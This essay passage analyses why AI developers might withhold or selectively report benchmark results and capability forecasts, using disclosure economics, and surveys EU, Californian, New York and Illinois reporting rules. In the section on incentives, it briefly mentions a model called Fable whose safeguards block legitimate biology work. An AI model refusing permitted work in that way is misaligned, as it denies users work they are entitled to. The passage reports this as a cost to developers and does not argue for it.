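In a hypothetical market, the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no firm publishes its test result, buyers expect a quality of 50, so any firm above 50 can get a better price by publishing. Once those firms publish, the remaining firms average 25, so every firm above 25 publishes too. The average of the rest then falls to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain from publishing.

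Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that firms can't lie about their results, that publishing is free, and that buyers know each firm has a result and notice when one is missing. These conditions often don't hold for AI developers' reports. For example, a customer who reads a launch table with eight benchmarks may not know that the previous model's table had ten.

**A cost of publishing.** In a 1983 paper, Robert Verrecchia showed how a cost stops the unravelling. Let c be the cost, and T the quality at which a firm gains equally from publishing and staying silent. Publishing is worth T − c to that firm. Silence is worth the average quality of all the firms below T, which is T/2 when quality is spread evenly from 0. The two are equal when:

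T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If publishing costs 10, firms with a quality below 20 stay silent, and buyers value them at 10. A firm with a quality of 15 would net only 5 by publishing, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. A firm with a quality of 30 would net 20, so it publishes. If publishing costs 25, half of the firms stay silent, and at 50 or more none of them publish.

An AI developer might not report a result because the test is expensive to run or because the information would be useful to competitors. A missing result is therefore weaker evidence of poor performance when the test is expensive than when it is cheap.

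**Doubt about who has a result.** Ronald Dye's model of 1985 explains silence even when publishing is free. Some firms have no result to publish and can't prove it, so firms with bad results can hide among them. Take 90 firms, of which 10 haven't run a test. The scores of the other 80 are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those that score below 25 stay silent:

| Silent firms | Number | Average quality |
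|---|---|---|
| Tested, with a score below 25 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Not tested | 10 | 50 |
| All silent firms | 30 | 25 |

Buyers can't tell firms that didn't run the test from firms that are hiding their scores, so they value every silent firm at 25. A firm that scored 10 therefore gains 15 by staying silent. If buyers believe that more firms may not have run the test, firms with higher scores also gain by hiding them.

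Dye's model fits capability forecasts well, because outsiders often don't know whether a developer has made one. It also suggests a modest remedy, which is to require developers to list every test they have run, even without the scores. A firm with a bad result could then no longer pass for one that had never run the test. The list would need to include tests of private variants, and somebody would have to check that it was complete.

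### Reasons to aim high, and reasons to aim low

High scores on general ability help a developer sell its models and raise money. A high score on dangerous capabilities, however, can require it to add safeguards or delay a release, and can bring closer attention from regulators. Safeguards can also make a model less useful, as Fable's do when they block legitimate work in biology. A developer may therefore have reason to advertise a skill to customers but play down the same skill in a risk assessment.

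A developer can give customers a high score and regulators a low one without inventing either. Suppose its model, Heron, scores 55, 57, 59, 61 and 63 in five runs of a medical test. The developer could advertise the best score, 63, to hospitals while telling a regulator that the average, 59, is below the threshold of 60. A rule fixed before the test, such as always using the average, would prevent this.

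Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer that may apply to AI developers. In the model, good news about a firm raises its value but also makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the firm. Wagenhofer found that some firms would then disclose only moderate results. If the other party is a regulator, a developer might publish only scores that are high enough to impress customers but not high enough to provoke new restrictions. A missing result on a dangerous capability could therefore be either very low or very high.

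Publishing forecasts carries different risks for a developer, because a failed forecast can embarrass it and an accurate one can help its rivals. A detailed capability forecast could easily meet the definition of proprietary information in Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), which is information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's future cash flows.

How much a developer loses by publishing a forecast depends on what rivals learn from it. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that encourages them. A developer may be happy to announce a lead that others can't easily copy. But if its forecast reveals that a particular training method still works with ten times the compute, competitors may invest in the method too. A forecast that gives only an expected score would reveal less than one that includes the calculation,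 but it would be harder to check.

### What the evidence establishes about motives

Developers have stated some of these motives publicly. OpenAI cited competition, as well as safety, when it withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. An Anthropic co-founder gave similar reasons for redacting much of METR's evidence about the speed of the company's research. No comparable evidence shows that a developer has hidden a forecast for fear of embarrassment, though that remains a plausible inference.

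| Subject | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Meta tested at least 27 variants before Llama 4 | Meta published the variant with the highest score |
| Llama 4 | The entry on Arena differed from the model people could download | Meta meant to mislead readers |
| Dangerous capabilities | Higher capability levels require stronger safeguards | Developers deliberately report low results |
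| Forecasts | OpenAI published predictions for GPT-4 only after training | Fear of failure or of helping rivals explains why developers publish so few in advance |

There is also evidence that developers do not always understate danger. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High level in biology, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. Both accepted stricter safeguards as a result. Smith notes that company managers also disclose bad news more often than these economic models predict, perhaps to build a reputation for honesty or avoid lawsuits, and AI developers may have the same reasons. Being caught publishing misleading results can also have consequences for staff. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and sidelined Meta's generative AI organisation.

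Many gaps in model reports could have innocent explanations. Developers work to release deadlines, and a test that takes three weeks may not fit between the end of training and the launch. Tests that involve many human participants can be slow and expensive. Forecasting methods are also immature, and researchers still disagree about which benchmark scores can be forecast, so a developer may withhold a forecast it doesn't trust. Some details of biological tests are dangerous to publish.

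Choosing among variants is also a normal part of development. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a developer often finishes with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and has to pick one. And a developer may drop a benchmark because it is faulty, as OpenAI said it did with SWE-bench Verified.

Researchers could check for selective publication by running the tests whose results a developer didn't publish. If deadlines and costs explain the missing results, the researchers' scores should be about as flattering as the published ones. If their scores are consistently less flattering, selection is more likely. For dangerous capabilities, unusually high scores on the missing tests would suggest selection. Researchers would have to use the same model version and settings, and account for the possibility that developers leave out harder tests because they cost more.

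### What could change the incentives

Large customers could count a missing result against the developer. A hospital group, for example, could require every bidder to list the medical tests it had run, the number of variants it had tried and the rule it had used to choose which score to report. Such a demand works best when the buyer is too large to ignore, because a small customer that insisted on these details might lose access to the model.

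Independent testing reduces what a developer can gain from withholding a result, because the result may come out anyway, but only if the tester controls what it publishes. On Arena, outsiders cast the votes, yet a developer can still withhold a private score. A tester could instead agree on the test with the developer in advance and publish the result whatever it is. Developers might then submit fewer early models for testing and so might discover problems later. Publishing private scores after a delay, along with the number of variants tested, would reduce this problem.

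Auditors could get information that tests alone can't provide. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts check developers' safety and security claims using confidential records, staff interviews and access to the models. An auditor could compare the tests in a company's internal records with those in its published report. This would address the problem in Dye's model, because the auditor would know whether the company had a result. Auditing claims about general ability would extend the proposal beyond its focus on safety and security.

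Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they recommend for frontier developers generally, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the next level, which they recommend the most advanced companies adopt soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, a clean audit would make a hidden result less likely but couldn't rule it out.

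An auditor that depends on the developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and require staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want a body to supervise auditors, and other ways of paying for audits. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they would benefit from demand for audits.

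Perhaps few companies would volunteer for this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive uses, and that they require developers with public contracts to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. Insurers would then have their own reason to ask what a company had tested and what it had left out of its reports.

A rule that binds every competitor at once could also make forecasts less costly. Imagine five developers. Publishing a forecast costs each of them 10 because its rivals learn from it, and reading one rival's forecast is worth 3:

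| Who publishes | Result for a developer that publishes | Result for a developer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | −10 | 3 |
| Four developers | −1 | 12 |
| All five | 2 | None remain |

All five developers are better off if everyone publishes than if nobody does. But each would do even better by reading the other four forecasts and keeping its own secret, so a voluntary agreement would be fragile. A rule that covered developers in only one country would have the same weakness. If reading a forecast were worth only 2, each developer would be 2 worse off even if all five published, and only the benefits to the public could justify a rule requiring publication.

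Lawmakers would still have to decide which results to require. Smith cites research finding that the best mandatory rule for firms is "conservative", which in accounting usually means disclosing bad news more readily than good. That makes sense if firms publish good news anyway. For AI models, however, either a low or a high score can be bad news, depending on the test, so requiring a complete list of the tests a developer ran would be safer.

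## What the law requires developers to report

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US state laws on advanced AI require a developer to publish every test it has run. The closest equivalent is a confidential report that developers of the most advanced models give to the European Commission. California requires a public report but lets developers choose most of its contents. New York and Illinois will do much the same from January 2027.

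### The European documentation form

Article 53, the AI Act's main provision on documentation, requires a developer to record how it trained and tested a general-purpose model and what the results were (European Commission, *Article 53*, text as of July 2026). The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see this record but must keep it confidential. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". It has to publish only a summary of the training content.

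Annex XI of the Act requires the record to cover, at minimum, the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, its data, and the compute and energy used. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models, the developer must also describe its evaluation methods and results in detail. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

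A developer can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies. Outside experts drafted the Code in three chapters. For the chapter on transparency, Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, included a form for developers to fill in. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies how precise some answers must be and who may see them:

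| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
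| Intended uses | About 200 words | About 200 words | About 200 words |

Suppose Heron's developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. The AI Office could obtain that figure, a national authority would get only "10^25", and a company making hospital software would get neither. The national authority would get the same figure for a rival model trained with twice as much compute.

Completed forms would fill many of the gaps that Costa found in compute data, but the authorities receive a form only if they ask for it, and they can't share it with forecasters.

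The form has no field for benchmark scores, for the range of tasks a model performs competently, or for how capable the next model is expected to be. Heron's developer could list both mathematics and medicine as intended uses, although Heron is far weaker in medicine.

Article 53 of the Act empowers the Commission to set measurement methods that allow for "comparable and verifiable documentation", particularly for the parts of Annex XI on compute and energy. Until the Commission does so, each developer describes its own methods on the form. Under these rules, developers give a fairly standard account of what went into a model, but no standard account of what it can do.

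### The confidential model report

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets much more demanding rules for models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

A company that signs up to this chapter writes a framework, which explains how it manages risks across its models, and a report on each model. The model report must include:

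- a high-level description of the model's capabilities and how they differ from those of the company's other models;
- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with people;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
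- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using such evaluators;
- a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ in capability.

Much of this overlaps with STREAM, but the Code is stricter about samples. The AI Office gets at least five per test, chosen at random, so the company can't pick the ones that look best.

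The duty to report "all results" also limits selective reporting, but only for tests that bear on systemic risk. It wouldn't have covered Meta's private scores on Arena, which measured how much people liked a model's answers.

A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first provides an interim version. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

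The public may get much less than the AI Office. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires a company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. Only the AI Office, therefore, can count on having several companies' full reports. Those reports would still describe different tests, but the AI Office would know how each company ran its tests and can ask for more samples.

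### Forecasting the next risk tier

The Code also requires a company to include a forecast in its framework. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

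The company may give its estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on forecasts made with other companies. The company sends the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Outsiders may never see the estimate, because the rule on public summaries applies to the framework too.

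Suppose that Heron's developer has reached its first tier for biological risk. It could estimate that it will exceed that tier between July 2027 and June 2028, or it could give probabilities:

| Date | Chance of having exceeded the tier |
|---|---|
| End of June 2027 | 20% |
| End of December 2027 | 50% |
| End of June 2028 | 80% |

If a model exceeds the tier in March 2027, the range was wrong, but the probabilities may still have been right, because they included a one-in-five chance of that happening before July. Companies must keep the framework up to date and record when, how and why they changed it, so the AI Office could collect such forecasts over time and look for a pattern of errors.

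When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If Heron's developer had twice reached a tier a year earlier than it expected, it would have reason to leave a wider margin next time.

This estimate is more than any developer promised at the Seoul summit, but it is narrower than Belfield's proposal for disclosure before training. It covers severe risks, not general ability. It also doesn't have to concern a particular training run, so the AI Office can't always check it against a planned amount of compute. A company could give a range of one to five years and be right almost regardless of what happened, although it would have to justify such a wide range.

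Samwald and colleagues also write that companies' information about future developments "will be understood as subject to change". This protects a company that forecasts honestly and later changes its plans, but it could also protect one that never took its forecast seriously. The AI Office therefore has good reason to keep every version of a company's forecast.

### What the Commission can enforce

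The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. From 2 August 2026, it can request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers against any developer over its documentation or forecasts. The Commission would find it easier to act on a missing estimate than on an inaccurate one, because the Code doesn't say how accurate an estimate must be.

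Signing the Code is an optional way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission its compliance by other adequate means. Only the Code asks for estimates of when a model will exceed a risk tier, and the Act doesn't mention them, so these forecasts have a weaker legal basis than compute documentation, which the Act itself requires.

### Three American state laws

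California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this applies to about five to eight companies.

California's SB 53 covers a model only if it is "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But the law doesn't require developers to report how general their covered models are.

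Large developers must publish a framework on catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report. It gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can include this in its usual system card.

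The law requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It doesn't require a capability forecast. The summaries may give officials some warning about a model before its release, the period that concerned METR. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

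SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could apply to a developer that played down a score that indicated danger, but not to one that exaggerated its model's skill at legal work. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time, which should cover a careful forecast that turned out wrong.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

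New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, which the New York State Senate has published, copies most of California's reporting duties almost word for word. It is slightly stricter about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

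New York will prescribe a format for one document, the disclosure statement that large developers must file. A new state office will choose the format, but the details listed in the law are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state will therefore have no uniform record of what each developer's models can do.

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. It imposes duties much like California's, including a published framework and transparency reports, and also requires annual audits by independent third parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires an audit.

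Illinois requires the developer to publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. This could raise questions about Accenture's work as an evaluator for Anthropic, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

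How much an audit reveals will depend on what the developer has promised. For example, Heron averaged 59 over five runs of a medical test, against a threshold of 60. If the developer committed in its framework to using the average of five runs, an auditor can confirm that Heron is below the threshold and object if the developer left out a run. If the developer promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor has little reason to object to any of the scores.

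### Voluntary alternatives

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to use an outside auditor or evaluator. The pledge resembles Illinois's requirement, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. The accord's reported terms don't include a capability forecast or a common way to present test results.

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD introduced a reporting framework for the code. Participants all answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, protect their systems, and document capabilities and limitations. The OECD publishes their answers.

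Readers can therefore compare two companies' answers to the same question, which none of the laws guarantees. But the questions are mainly about an organisation's practices. If two companies both answer that they test models for biological risks before release, a reader learns that their policies are similar but not whose model is more capable.

| Instrument | Breadth of capability? | Forecast? | Prescribed form? | Public? | Verification? |
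|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI and the EU documentation form | Intended uses only | No | Yes, though optional | No | AI Office can request and check it |
| EU safety and security chapter | High-level description | Yes, for risk tiers; general description of later models | Required contents, but no set layout | Summary, if necessary | AI Office; outside evaluators unless the company justifies an exception |
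| California's SB 53 | Intended uses only | No | Required contents only | Yes, with redactions | No audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Intended uses only | No | Only for ownership and contacts | Yes, with redactions | No audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | None listed in the summary | None listed in the summary | Required contents only | Yes, including an audit summary | Annual audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Voluntary auditor or evaluator |
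| Hiroshima framework | Questions about documentation | No | Yes, a questionnaire | Yes | Self-reported |

### Two companies' thresholds

The EU Code and the state laws all let companies define their own thresholds, which affects how far those thresholds can be compared. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are an example.

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High, as defined in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, are the companies' lower levels and are worded similarly. Both concern meaningful help to people with a basic technical background in creating known threats. If each company has a model at this level, a reader can reasonably conclude that both models pose the same kind of danger, but can't tell from the labels which would give more help, because neither definition quantifies "meaningful".

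The definitions differ more at the next level. Anthropic's CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, while OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help. A model that makes an existing expert much more effective but can't do the expert's job could therefore be Critical under OpenAI's definition and still be below CB-2 under Anthropic's.

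This affects the forecasts that the EU Code requires. If Anthropic expected to exceed CB-1 in 2028 and OpenAI expected to exceed High in 2027, OpenAI's models wouldn't necessarily be improving faster, because the two dates would refer to different events. To compare the forecasts, the AI Office would have to ask both companies when they expected to reach the same level.

The current rules make it hard to impose a shared definition, although one would be easy to supply. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for a hypothetical developer, includes sample wording for a tier about cyberattacks that a model can carry out autonomously. METR notes that companies can customise this wording and that the EU Code doesn't prescribe it. The November 2025 edition also marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. The overlap between the two makes it easier for a company to satisfy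 both with one document, but companies could still set different thresholds.

### How much freedom to leave developers

Lawmakers have good reasons not to prescribe particular tests. A Joint Research Centre report on systemic risks describes the current range of safety benchmarks as "still in development". If a 2024 law had required every developer to report SWE-bench Verified scores, companies would still have been reporting them after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026.

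The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped fixed key performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. It said readers should not expect such indicators in the final version.

Flexible duties also let governments act before researchers agree on the tests. An analysis for the California State Assembly warned that waiting for stronger evidence of a risk could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly improved. Flexible duties also had a better chance of becoming law. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training and to undergo outside audits. SB 53, which the Assembly's analysis called much narrower and "very light-touch", became law.

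But SB 53's own findings state that not all developers report consistently enough, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. New York's law contains nearly the same finding. Both laws make reporting mandatory, but neither standardises the results. Because an ordinary system card is enough, two companies can comply while using different tests, harnesses and scoring rules. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to be consistent with the industry's best practices.

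Lawmakers could standardise which facts developers report about each test and let developers choose the tests. The EU's documentation form already takes this approach to training, requiring developers to report compute to two significant figures without limiting how much they use. A similar form for evaluations would add little work in Europe for the most advanced developers, since the Code already requires them to include most of these details in the model report.

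A standard form for forecasts would need to ask every company about the same event, as well as use the same fields. Regulators could define one capability level for each major risk and ask every company for the probability of reaching it within 6, 12 and 24 months. Companies could keep their own tiers for deciding on safeguards. Researchers would probably have to revise the common level as the tests improved, and forecasts made after a revision would not be comparable with earlier ones. Regulators would therefore need to ask for forecasts of both the old and new levels during the changeover.

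The Commission may be able to make some of these changes without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XI as technology develops. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year from January 2027, but its review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what they report. New York's act has a section on rulemaking, which might allow the new state office to ask for more uniform reports.
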